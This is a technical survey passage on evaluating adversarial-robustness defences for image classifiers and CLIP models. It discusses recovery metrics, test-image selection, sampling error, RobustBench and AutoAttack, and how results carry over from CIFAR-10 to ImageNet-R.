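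A recovery value above 1 means the defended model did better on attacked images than the undefended model did on clean ones. This can happen when a defence corrects some of the model's ordinary mistakes. For example, if C is 80%, A is 70% and D is 82%, recovery is 12/10, or 1.2. The restored share always lies between 0 and 1, because it is a fraction of the images on which the attack succeeded.

Large positive or negative values usually mean that the attack did little damage. If C is 80% and A is 78% on 1,000 images, the model gets 20 fewer images right under attack. If D is 79%, recovery is 0.5. Ten more correct answers would raise it to 1, and ten fewer would lower it to 0. If the attack doesn't change accuracy, the denominator is zero and recovery is undefined. An average over several attacks has the same problem, because one result with a tiny denominator can outweigh all the others.

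Robust accuracy and the points gained remain stable in these cases. Reports of normalised recovery should also give C, A and D, so that readers can see how much accuracy there was to recover.

### Images that are easy to defend

The choice of test images can affect recovery even more than the choice of formula. Pestana and colleagues showed this in 2020 with their attack-resistant photographs, which three classifiers still labelled correctly after PGD at ε = 0.01. They compared these with images that had not passed that test, across several models and attacks, using two defences that process the image before classification. One defence, ResUpNet, separates an image's brightness from its colour and tries to restore the brightness. The other, BaRT, applies a random series of transformations such as blurring and compression.

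The results below are for the ResNet classifier under PGD at ε = 0.04 (about 10/255). The recovery figures come from applying the formula to the published accuracies.

| Images | Clean | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with ResUpNet | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for resistance | 98.0% | 17.5% | 79.2% | 0.77 |
| Others | 81.2% | 0% | 6% | 0.07 |

The model, attack and defence are the same in both rows. A paper that tested ResUpNet only on the selected images could report that the defence recovered three quarters of the lost accuracy, while one that tested it only on the others could report that it hardly worked. Normalising doesn't remove this difference, because it adjusts for how much accuracy the attack destroyed but not for how easily a defence can restore each image.

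The 6% is probably too low. Pestana and colleagues also report an "adversarial defence-friendly" score, which they describe as the proportion of images that a defence recovers. For ResNet with ResUpNet at the same attack strength, the score is between 0.14 and 0.27 on three sets of ordinary images and between 0.77 and 0.79 on three sets of selected ones. The set that scores 0.27 has the same name as the one with 6% in the accuracy results, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Allowing for rounding, the seven clean accuracies for that set are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that some of its figures come from a single batch of 64 images. Even on the defence-friendly score, the selected sets are at least 50 percentage points ahead of the ordinary ones.

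The defence-friendly score is one of three that the paper proposes for checking whether a test set is unusually easy. The "adversarial robust dataset" score is the share of images on which an attack of a given strength fails to change the model's answer. The "adversarial minimum perturbation" score is the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on more than a chosen share of the images, found by raising the budget in steps. The printed procedure for the defence-friendly score is a copy of the one for the adversarial robust dataset score and never applies a defence. The published defence-friendly scores are close to the defended accuracies on the selected images, so in practice the score seems to be the same as robust accuracy.

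At the weaker setting of ε = 0.01, there is almost nothing to recover on the selected images, because ResNet scores 99.8% on them under PGD without any defence. BaRT lowers this to 93.9%, and ResUpNet lowers it by 13.8 points to 86.0%. Normalised recovery is useless here because the same 13.8-point drop can produce a Positive or negative score, depending on which clean accuracy is used. The paper gives ResNet's clean accuracy on the selected images as 98.0% in one place and 100% in another. With the first figure, ResUpNet's recovery is (86.0 − 99.8) / (98.0 − 99.8), or about +7.7. With the second, it is −69.

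The 99.8% result is also circular and cannot show that some images are naturally robust. ResNet was one of the three classifiers used to select the images, and the selection attack was PGD at the same strength, so the images had to pass this test to be included.

Other results in the paper are less circular. VGG, an older classifier, had no part in the selection. Without a defence, under PGD at ε = 0.01, it scored 54.3% on the selected images and 0% on the others. With ResUpNet at ε = 0.04, it scored 59.9% and 6% respectively. Resistance to attack and ease of defence therefore carry over to some extent from one classifier to another. The cause of resistance is partly visible in an image's texture. A simple classifier using only texture statistics distinguished selected from unselected images with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Images with less contrast between neighbouring pixels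 were more likely to be resistant.

### Leaving out images the model gets wrong

Few researchers select images for their resistance to attack, but many test only on images that the undefended model classified correctly. The main argument for this, cited by Pestana and colleagues, is that an attack on a misclassified image succeeds by default. Including such images mixes the model's ordinary errors with those caused by the attack. Excluding them sets C to 100%, and the competing definitions of attack success then give the same value.

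Filtering also raises robust accuracy without any improvement in the defence. In the invented example, it removes the 20 images that the model got wrong from the start. The defended model gets 59 of the other 80 right, so its robust accuracy rises from 60% to 74%. The points gained rise from 40 to about 49. Normalised recovery falls from 0.67 to 0.65 because the filter removes the one image that the defence newly corrected. The restored share stays at 70%. According to Pestana and colleagues, some defence papers have used hand-picked clean images and reported accuracies near 100%.

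The filter also ties the test set to a particular model. A stronger model classifies more images correctly, including some difficult ones that a weaker model would have removed, so two papers that both test on "correctly classified ImageNet images" may use very different photographs. Requiring several models to classify each image correctly narrows the selection further. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) kept only the ImageNet validation images that all seven of their models classified correctly, which left 19,025 of 50,000 (38%).

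Even these images varied greatly in how easily they changed label. About half were misclassified by at least one of the seven models after plain noise or a change of contrast, without an attack algorithm, though the allowed change was large, at 38/255. Ozbulak and colleagues found that an image was easier to attack when the model's second choice of label was nearly as probable as its first. Filtering for correctness doesn't separate these narrowly correct answers from confident ones.

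The restored share counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, so it excludes free successes without any filtering. For robust accuracy, the full test set is the safer choice because users cannot remove difficult images in advance. A paper that filters its test set should report how many images it removed and which model it used to select them.

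### Sampling error

A score on a sample of images also depends on which images happened to be in it. If a model is right on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 81% accuracy on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000), or about ±2.4 points. It would be ±7.7 points on 100 images, ±0.8 on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and ±0.4 on all 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R. These margins cover only random sampling error. They don't account for a weak attack or a test set chosen to be easy, and a larger sample corrects neither.

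In the margin of error for the restored share, n is the number of images on which the attack succeeded. If an attack fools the model on 600 of 1,000 images and the defence restores 70% of those 600, the margin is ±3.7 percentage points. If the attack fools the model on only 50 images and the defence restores the same share, the margin is ±12.7 points.

Ozbulak and colleagues measured this kind of variation. They drew 1,000 images at random from their 19,025, recorded how often adversarial examples made on one model also fooled another, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The highest and lowest success rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about the same spread, though they take it as evidence that the choice of images heavily influences results. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, and the extremes of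 10,000 samples typically lie nearly four standard errors either side of the average, or about 12 points apart. Two random samples would nearly always differ by much less.

Testing two defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose defence X scores 81% and defence Y 79%. If the researchers tested them on separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin on the two-point difference is ±3.5 points, and Y may well be the better defence. If both faced the same 1,000 images, most of the luck cancels out, because an unusually hard image tends to count against both. Only the images on which the defences disagree affect the difference. With b images that only X gets right and c that only Y gets right, the margin is

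± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

If b is 40 and c is 20, the difference is again two points, but the margin is ±1.5, enough to favour X. If the defences disagree on many more images, with b at 140 and c at 120, the margin is ±3.2 and most of the benefit of pairing disappears. Pairing also works when the attacker makes a separate adversarial copy for each defence, as long as both copies come from the same original image. To use the formula, readers need the number of disagreements, which they cannot work out from two accuracies in a results table.

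## How far do CIFAR-10 results carry over to other images?

RobustBench lists far more defences for CIFAR-10 than for any other dataset. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 entries on its leaderboards for adversarial attacks: 118 for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 (photographs of the same size in 100 classes) and 30 for ImageNet. RobustBench has no leaderboard for ImageNet-R or COCO, so a CIFAR-10 score is often the main standardised evidence about a defence. The limited evidence suggests that adversarially trained models keep roughly the same ranking when the dataset changes, while the ranking of test-time defences for CLIP often changes.

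### Why CIFAR-10 became the standard

CIFAR-10's small images reduce the heavy computation that adversarial training requires. Testing also takes a lot of computation, even on small images, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a fixed quarter of CIFAR-10's test images. As a result, its accuracies came out about half a point above RobustBench's. Once many defences had CIFAR-10 scores, new ones needed one for comparison.

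Some researchers now prefer to test on CIFAR-100, which is harder than CIFAR-10. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compared its training method with nine others on CIFAR-100, partly because CIFAR-10 may not be representative enough and partly because CIFAR-100 should be closer to larger practical tasks.

### How RobustBench works

By 2021 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked and which only made the usual attacks fail. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to test defences in the same way. Each leaderboard has a fixed perturbation budget, and CIFAR-100 has the same budgets as CIFAR-10. The organisers run AutoAttack on each model themselves. Submitters must have a public paper and share the trained weights, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers can temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the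 result as unverified and may remove it.

RobustBench excludes models that use randomness, models that use an optimisation loop, and models whose gradients are generally zero. A defence can cause zero gradients by rounding every colour value to one of a few levels, so that a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output. The gradient then doesn't show an attack how to change the input, even though larger changes within the allowed limit may still cause errors. Testing such defences properly requires an attack designed for each one. RobustBench's website describes these adaptive tests as valuable but very slow and impossible to standardise. The restrictions make the scores easier to compare but exclude many test-time defences.

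Outsiders can also submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy from any attack next to the AutoAttack result. AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, since this suggests that the gradients were misleading. The CIFAR-10 model that scored 18.50% in Croce and Hein's tests triggered this warning. Its original paper had reported 52.4%, and its accuracy fell further, to 7.40%, when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points.

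### The standings in 2026

These were the leading models under the ℓ∞ norm in July 2026, according to Bunzel. The last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Leading model | Clean | Robust | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 0.60 |
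| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 0.79 |

MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small deviations of its internal values from their averages. The best CIFAR-10 model in March 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the record has since risen by almost nine points. The newest model on the leaderboards dates from 2024, so the standings are a poor guide to more recent work.

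*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, lists models other than MeanSparse in first place on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probably because it used an older copy of the leaderboard. Three methods that it reports on both lists kept the same order, ranking 5th, 9th and 43rd on CIFAR-10 and 1st, 4th and 17th on CIFAR-100. Together with MeanSparse's lead on all three datasets, this suggests that a good CIFAR-10 rank is a useful guide to results on other images for adversarially trained models, although three methods are a very small sample.

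The scores themselves carry over much less well. The leading model's robust accuracy is 30 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, with the same image size and budget. Robust accuracy in the table is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, but the ImageNet budget is only half as large.

The loss in clean accuracy also varies between datasets. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A wider comparison that includes approximate matches gives 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, but this is probably too high, because the 95.34% baseline it uses for the leading CIFAR-100 model is a similar network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

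### Is AutoAttack too strong?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because it changes images so much that a simple detector could catch nearly all the altered ones. They also argue that results on small images don't generalise to larger ones.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into patterns that vary slowly or rapidly across it. A standard classifier then learns which pattern strengths are typical of attacked images. One version of the detector analyses the image itself, and another analyses the network's internal values. Lorenz and colleagues measured how often an attack both fools the network and escapes detection:

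success under detection = attack success rate × share of attacked images the detector misses.

Six attacks were tested on an ordinary network without adversarial training. The table shows how successful four of them were when the version of the detector that analyses the image was in use.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
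| PGD | 0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

All four attacks fooled the undefended network on at least 99% of images. DeepFool, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and the detector missed about half of the images from each. The detector caught AutoAttack's images more often than those from other attacks, even when Lorenz and colleagues tried a range of perturbation budgets.

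The detector also raises false alarms, which this measure doesn't count. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the published scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 images when tested against AutoAttack, and about 34% of clean ImageNet images at 32 pixels and 39% at 64 pixels. It missed fewer attacks on the larger images partly because it flagged more images of every kind. The version that analyses the network's internal values wrongly flagged less than 1% of clean ImageNet images at both sizes.

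The main reply to Lorenz and colleagues is that RobustBench measures worst-case accuracy and doesn't assume a detector. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier gets right under every change within the budget. A single change that causes an error therefore means the classifier fails on that image, even if a detector could have noticed the change. A defender can test a detector together with the classifier, but the attacker can then look for changes that get past both. The results for DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack show that such changes were easy to find against this detector.

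Using an undefended network also makes AutoAttack's changes look more excessive than they would against a robust one. Changes much smaller than 8/255 usually fool an undefended network, so an attack that uses the whole budget changes the image more than necessary. Against a network trained to resist 8/255, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack would need larger changes too, and the detector might catch more of them, but Lorenz and colleagues did not test this.

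Their objection still matters when choosing a model, because a company with a good detector may not want to give up clean accuracy for protection against changes the detector would catch anyway.

AutoAttack's standard output can also be weaker than it appears. The attack calculates fractional colour values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, found that about 38% of AutoAttack's adversarial examples failed after conversion to whole numbers. An attacker who expects the conversion could round the values during the search, so the conversion probably doesn't protect a defender much.

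### Test-time defences change places

Wang and colleagues tested eight test-time defences for CLIP, including their own *Backdoor as Probe*, on the same 16 datasets. The robust accuracies below are for ViT-L/14, a large CLIP image encoder. The attack was ten-step PGD at 1/255 on every dataset, so differences in budget cannot explain the changes in the order of the defences. STL10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but larger images, at 96 by 96 pixels.

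| Defence | What it does | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor as Probe | Detects attacked images and corrects them | 60.7% | 53.7% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| R-TPT | Tunes the prompts and combines several views of the image | 60.0% | 82.1% | 58.3% | 93.4% |
| LPF | Filters out fine detail | 43.2% | 71.0% | 40.3% | 91.7% |
| Anti-Adv | Alters the image to make the model surer of its answer | 37.1% | 78.5% | 51.8% | 93.3% |
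| TTC | Counterattacks with a small change to the image | 35.8% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 53.2% |
| TTE | Combines the answers for several transformed copies | 32.4% | 47.0% | 37.9% | 88.9% |
| ET3 | Alters the image to lower an "energy" score from CLIP | 16.1% | 45.9% | 27.7% | 72.4% |
| HD | Alters the image by attacking all the labels at once | 10.1% | 40.5% | 26.7% | 67.8% |

Backdoor as Probe and R-TPT are almost level on ImageNet, but R-TPT is 28 points ahead on CIFAR-10. Anti-Adv and TTC are also close on ImageNet but 60 points apart on CIFAR-10. Seven of the 28 possible pairs of the eight defences change order between the two datasets. The CIFAR-10 ranking partly predicts the ImageNet ranking, but it would have misled anyone using it to pick the best defence for ImageNet.

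The order of the defences also depends on the encoder, so a defence that ranks low on CIFAR-10 with one encoder may rank higher with another. With ViT-B/32, a smaller model with larger patches, Backdoor as Probe leads on both ImageNet (43.6%) and CIFAR-10 (63.1%). With ViT-B/16, R-TPT leads on both, at 51.0% and 69.2%. TTC is last on CIFAR-10 with ViT-L/14 but second with ViT-B/32, where it scores 43.3%.

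### CLIPure and other purifiers

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies CLIP's embedding of an image rather than its pixels. The simpler version, CLIPure-Cos, measures how similar the embedding is to that of "a photo of a", a phrase that names no object. In a test on 512 ImageNet images, this similarity separated clean images from attacked ones far better than a diffusion model's estimate of how likely the pixels were. The defence therefore moves the image's embedding to increase this similarity.

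If z is the image's embedding, t is the embedding of the blank sentence and u is z scaled to length 1, each step is

u ← u + η · ∂cos(z, t)/∂u,

where η is the step size. The defence restores the embedding's original length after each step, repeats this ten times and then picks a label in the usual way. Scaling to length 1 matters because CLIP compares only directions. Without it, Zhang, Bi and colleagues struggled to get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet. A second version, CLIPure-Diff, replaces the similarity with an estimate from a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings.

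They compared both versions with two defences that purify pixels. DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, while LM-EDM adjusts the image to increase its likelihood under a diffusion model. They used 1,000 random test images per dataset and gradient attacks from AutoAttack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust, 8/255 | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust, 4/255 |
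|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2% | 88.0% | 73.1% | 65.0% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| LM-EDM | 87.9% | 71.7% | 69.7% | 18.7% |

CLIPure-Cos keeps about 95% of its clean accuracy on both datasets, but Zhang, Bi and colleagues warn that the attack could not follow gradients properly through the purification steps. They say that it was not a genuine adaptive attack and that the results reflect gradient obfuscation, in which misleading gradients stop the attacker from finding changes that would work. Such an attack could fail equally on any dataset, so the similar results are not strong evidence that the defence carries over. The weakness of the attack also means that the 91.1% is not comparable with MeanSparse's 75.28%, and RobustBench's rule against optimisation loops would exclude CLIPure in any case.

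CIFAR-10 results can be a poor guide to performance on other images. The two pixel purifiers, LM-EDM and DiffPure, are 0.4 points apart on CIFAR-10, well within the sampling error for 1,000 images, but DiffPure is almost 26 points ahead on ImageNet. The comparison doesn't identify the cause of this difference, because the defences use different diffusion models on the two datasets and problems with the attack may have affected these figures too.

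### What might cause the differences

Having more classes makes the task harder but doesn't seem to change the ranking of defences much. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, and in Wang and colleagues' tests with ViT-L/14, every defence had lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Undefended CLIP's clean accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 65.0%. But only one of the 28 pairs of defences changed order, with TTE overtaking Backdoor as Probe. Going from ten classes to a hundred therefore explains much of the drop in scores but almost none of the reordering. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the effect of that further increase hasn't been tested at a fixed image size.

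Image size may better explain the results for Backdoor as Probe. Its robust accuracy rises from 53.7% on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% on STL10, which has the same number of classes but larger images. With ViT-L/14, it keeps the smallest share of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, a set of 64 by 64 pixel satellite images. The pattern doesn't hold with ViT-B/16, where the defence keeps nearly all its clean accuracy on EuroSAT and about two thirds on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. TTC doesn't fit the explanation either, since it also comes last on STL10.

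STL10 also differs from CIFAR-10 in that its images came from ImageNet, which Wang and colleagues used to set up their defence. They set the detection threshold so that 95% of clean ImageNet images would fall below it, and used the same threshold everywhere. Enlarged CIFAR-10 images may produce different responses, in which case a new threshold could improve the result. To separate the effect of image source from that of size, a researcher could shrink the same ImageNet photographs to several sizes and test every defence on each. Lorenz and colleagues used shrunken photographs this way, but only to study how easily a detector spots attacks on an undefended network.

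A filter may also suit one resolution better than another. In Wang and colleagues' results, LPF lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 3.9 to 5.8 points, depending on the encoder. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points with two encoders and lowered it by 1.2 with the third. This is the opposite of what the image sizes would suggest, because a blur that spreads each pixel over its neighbours removes more of the content of a 32-pixel image than of a 224-pixel one.

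Enlargement could explain this result. A CIFAR-10 photograph enlarged for CLIP has very little detail at the scale of a single pixel, so a mild filter applied after enlargement would remove little besides the attacker's noise. An ImageNet photograph has real detail at that scale, and the filter would remove some of it too. This explanation is conjecture, because accuracy doesn't measure what the filter removed.

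The order of attack and enlargement could matter for the same reason. An attacker who works on the enlarged image can add noise that varies from one pixel to the next, which a filter removes easily. If the attacker alters the original 32 by 32 image, enlargement spreads each change over an area about seven pixels wide, and the same filter would leave much more of it in place. But the attacker also controls far fewer values, so the attack may be weaker before any defence acts. Wang and colleagues' formula adds the attacker's change to the image that enters the encoder, which suggests that enlargement came first. Testing the same defences against both kinds of attack at the same budget would show whether the defences' ranking changes.

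### Tests on more than one of the three datasets

Zhang, Bi and colleagues also tested CLIPure on 13 smaller classification datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-R. Its average robust accuracy at 4/255 was about twice that of the best adversarially trained CLIP model in the comparison, but the warning about their attack applies here too. Wang and colleagues tested Backdoor as Probe on CIFAR-10 and on captions for 100 COCO images, but not on ImageNet-R. The defence raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 52.6 points with ViT-L/14, while caption scores for attacked COCO images rose by only 3.5 and 4.5 points out of 100 under two attacks. The COCO attacks had a budget of 16/255, sixteen times the CIFAR-10 budget, and targeted a model that writes text, so the smaller gain may have little to do with the images.

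## How does the shift in ImageNet-R affect measured recovery?

A defence that works equally well on photographs and drawings can still score much lower on the drawings, because the model recognises fewer of them to begin with. Suppose a model classifies a share c of the clean images correctly, an attack fools it on all of those, and the defence restores a share r of them. Defended accuracy is then

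D = c × r.

With r = 0.8, defended accuracy is 72% when c = 0.9 and 32% when c = 0.4. Normalised recovery is 0.8 in both cases, because it divides the accuracy recovered by the accuracy lost to the attack. A low robust accuracy on ImageNet-R may therefore come from a lower c, a lower r or both. For CLIP models, the available evidence suggests that a lower c is the main cause. For models trained only on CIFAR-10, both c and r fall when the images change.

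### When the calculation fails

The calculation assumes that the attack always succeeds. If it fails on some images, the formula still holds when r is defined as the share of initially correct images that are correct at the end, but r then also counts images the defence never had to repair.

It also assumes that no image the model got wrong at first becomes right. If a share g of those images do,

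D = c × r + (1 − c) × g.

With r = 0.8 and g = 0.1, the extra term adds one point when c = 0.9 and six points when c = 0.4, so it matters most on datasets where the model does badly.

In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results in which g cannot be zero. Their defence, CSR, compares CLIP's embedding of an image with its embedding of a blurred copy. If the two differ a lot, CSR treats the image as attacked and alters it in three small steps, moving its embedding towards the blurred copy's and away from where it started. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, the defended model was more accurate on attacked images than undefended CLIP was on clean ones for four of 16 datasets. On FGVCAircraft, where the task is to identify an aircraft's model, the defended model scored 31.2% on attacked images and undefended CLIP scored 23.1% on clean ones. For c × r to equal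 31.2%, r would have to be 1.35.

The attack probably supplies the missing information, because PGD uses the correct label to decide which way to push an image. Nie and colleagues suggest that CSR exploits this direction. Moving away from the attacked embedding can bring an image closer to its correct label, even if CLIP had misclassified the clean version. Their ImageNet results at 4/255 fit this explanation. CSR scored 60.3% against an attack that pushes images away from the correct label, but 49.7% against one that doesn't use labels and pushes images away from their original embeddings. The two attacks may also differ in strength, so the comparison isn't conclusive. CSR's tests did not include ImageNet-R, where an ordinary classifier's many mistakes on clean images would leave plenty of room for such gains.

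### How much accuracy there is to restore

Hendrycks and colleagues measured clean accuracy on ImageNet-R and on the matching photographs in ImageNet-200. These figures date from 2020, and all the models are versions of ResNet.

| Model | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-152 (larger model) | 93.2% | 41.3% |
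| ResNet-50, trained on restyled photographs | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 31.4% |

A defence that restored 80% of ResNet-50's correct answers would score 73.7% on the photographs and 28.9% on the renditions. The same defence would score 37.4% on the renditions if researchers applied it to the model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of distorting training images. The score would rise by more than eight points even though the defence had not improved.

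The adversarially trained model has the smallest gap between the two datasets, at 43.5 points, but also the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-R. Whether to call it more robust to the shift depends on the measure. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argue that a comparison should first allow for accuracy on the standard test set. They plotted the accuracies of ordinary ImageNet models on a standard and a shifted test set and fitted a line, after rescaling both axes. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

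ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. A positive value means that the model does better on the shifted images than ordinary models with the same standard accuracy.

A training method can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, τ, which is the change in shifted accuracy that the method produces in a given model. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table, τ is 31.4 − 36.1, or −4.7 points.

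Other adversarially trained models did better. One combined PGD training with layers that remove noise from the network's internal values. It had the highest effective robustness (ρ = 22.7 points) on ImageNet-R of any adversarially trained model that Taori and colleagues describe, and its τ was +5.7. AdvProp, which trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images, had ρ = 7.5 and reached 57.8% accuracy, the best of any model without extra training data.

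These results are for unattacked renditions, so they concern c, not r. They also don't extend to every kind of shift. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, effective robustness was almost uncorrelated with resistance to PGD (−0.05). The results differ plausibly because adversarial training makes a model rely less on fine texture, which renditions change and new photographs do not.

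### Unfamiliar to which model?

ImageNet-R is a large shift for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a much smaller one for a model that has already seen many renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that models trained on a billion Instagram pictures can do well on ImageNet-R, but Instagram contains renditions, so their success may reflect familiarity more than an ability to generalise. Training on the larger ImageNet collection in the table, which has about ten times as many labelled images as the usual one, added only 1.1 points.

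CLIP belongs with the Instagram models, because its training images came from the web and almost certainly include cartoons, toys, tattoos and paintings. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that undefended CLIP correctly classified 87.9% of clean ImageNet-R images, compared with 83.3% on Caltech101. If r were the same on both datasets, a defence for this model should score higher on ImageNet-R.

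### Why the restored share might change

Recovery may be lower on ImageNet-R because renditions may have smaller margins than photographs, meaning that the model's top answer leads the runner-up by less. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.06 in cosine similarity for a photograph of a lobster and by 0.02 for a plush lobster. If a defence removes most of an attack but the remainder still cuts each lead by 0.03, the model labels the photograph correctly but not the toy. Ozbulak and colleagues found that ImageNet photographs with a close second choice were easier to attack, but both the smaller margins of renditions and their effect on recovery are still conjecture.

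Three other mechanisms have had at least a partial test:

- Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet may adapt an encoder to photographs at the expense of other images. Tests on ImageNet-R support this, but mainly through c.
- A purifier trained on photographs may distort drawings, removing lines or adding photographic texture. The evidence is indirect and mostly against a large effect.
- A detection or stopping threshold set on one kind of image may be wrong for another. Tests on sketches found a small effect, but ImageNet-R itself is untested.

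### Results from 706 models

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 60,700 adversarial evaluations of 706 models, most of them adversarially trained. Robustness fell by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm (8/255), 31 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm (0.5) and 24 points on ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm (4/255).

Each headline figure also appears to be an average of two tests, one using new images with the attack the model had trained against, and one using the original images with a different attack. Changing the images alone lowered recovery by 18, 20 and 27 points.

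ImageNet-R was used only in the ImageNet setting, as one of four naturally collected test sets. The average over those four makes up half of the dataset-shift score, and 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise and fog, make up the other half. ImageNet-R therefore has a weight of one eighth in the 27-point result, and the loss on renditions alone could be much larger or smaller. The nearest equivalent for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR10-R, a set of renditions with CIFAR-10's classes. Models in the ℓ∞ setting lost an average of 38 points on it, more than twice the average for all dataset shifts.

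A loss in robust accuracy combines changes in c and r. Published results for individual models are enough to separate the two roughly. For an adversarially trained model, r is the share of its correct answers that remain correct under attack, or robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 models, named after their training methods, on the original test images and averaged over the shifted ones.

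| Model | Original: clean | Original: robust | Share kept | Shifted: clean | Shifted: robust | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2% | 70.7% | 0.76 | 76.0% | 44.4% | 0.58 |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.6% | 0.62 | 66.5% | 31.6% | 0.48 |
| FBF | 83.3% | 43.3% | 0.52 | 64.9% | 25.3% | 0.39 |

If BDM had kept the same share of its correct answers (r) on the shifted images, its robust accuracy there would have been 57.7%. It was 44.4%, so lower clean accuracy explains about half of the 26-point loss and a lower r explains the rest. For all three models, r falls by about a quarter. Smaller margins would produce this pattern, but the experiment didn't measure them.

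Li and colleagues conclude that the most robust models lose the most under a shift. BDM loses about 30 points and FBF about 18, averaged over changes of image and attack. But the losses are almost equal as proportions of each model's original robust accuracy, at 43% and 42%. When a shift reduces every model's score by the same factor, the models with higher scores always lose more points.

For most types of image shift, robust accuracy on the shifted images increased almost linearly with robust accuracy on the originals. Extending the ImageNet line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original photographs gives only 43% on the shifted images. Current models are far from 100%, so this is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that improving robustness on the original photographs will not be enough to make models robust on shifted images.

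### Fine-tuned CLIP models

*AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test of the c × r calculation on ImageNet-R. It compares four ways of adversarially fine-tuning a small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet photographs. TeCoA trains the encoder to label attacked images correctly. PMG-AFT adds guidance from the original CLIP, and TGA-ZSR is designed to keep the model's attention on the same parts of the image.

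Their own method, AGFT, replaces the correct label with the original CLIP's opinion of the clean image. Let sⱼ be the original model's cosine similarity between that image and label j. The training target is

pⱼ = exp(γ · sⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(γ · sₖ / τ),

where τ here is a temperature (not relative robustness) and γ is set to 0.4 to make the target less confident. If qⱼ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to label j for the attacked image, training minimises −Σ pⱼ log qⱼ. The target might give most of the probability to one breed of dog but some to similar breeds. Cui and colleagues argue that keeping these relationships helps the model with images and labels outside its fine-tuning data.

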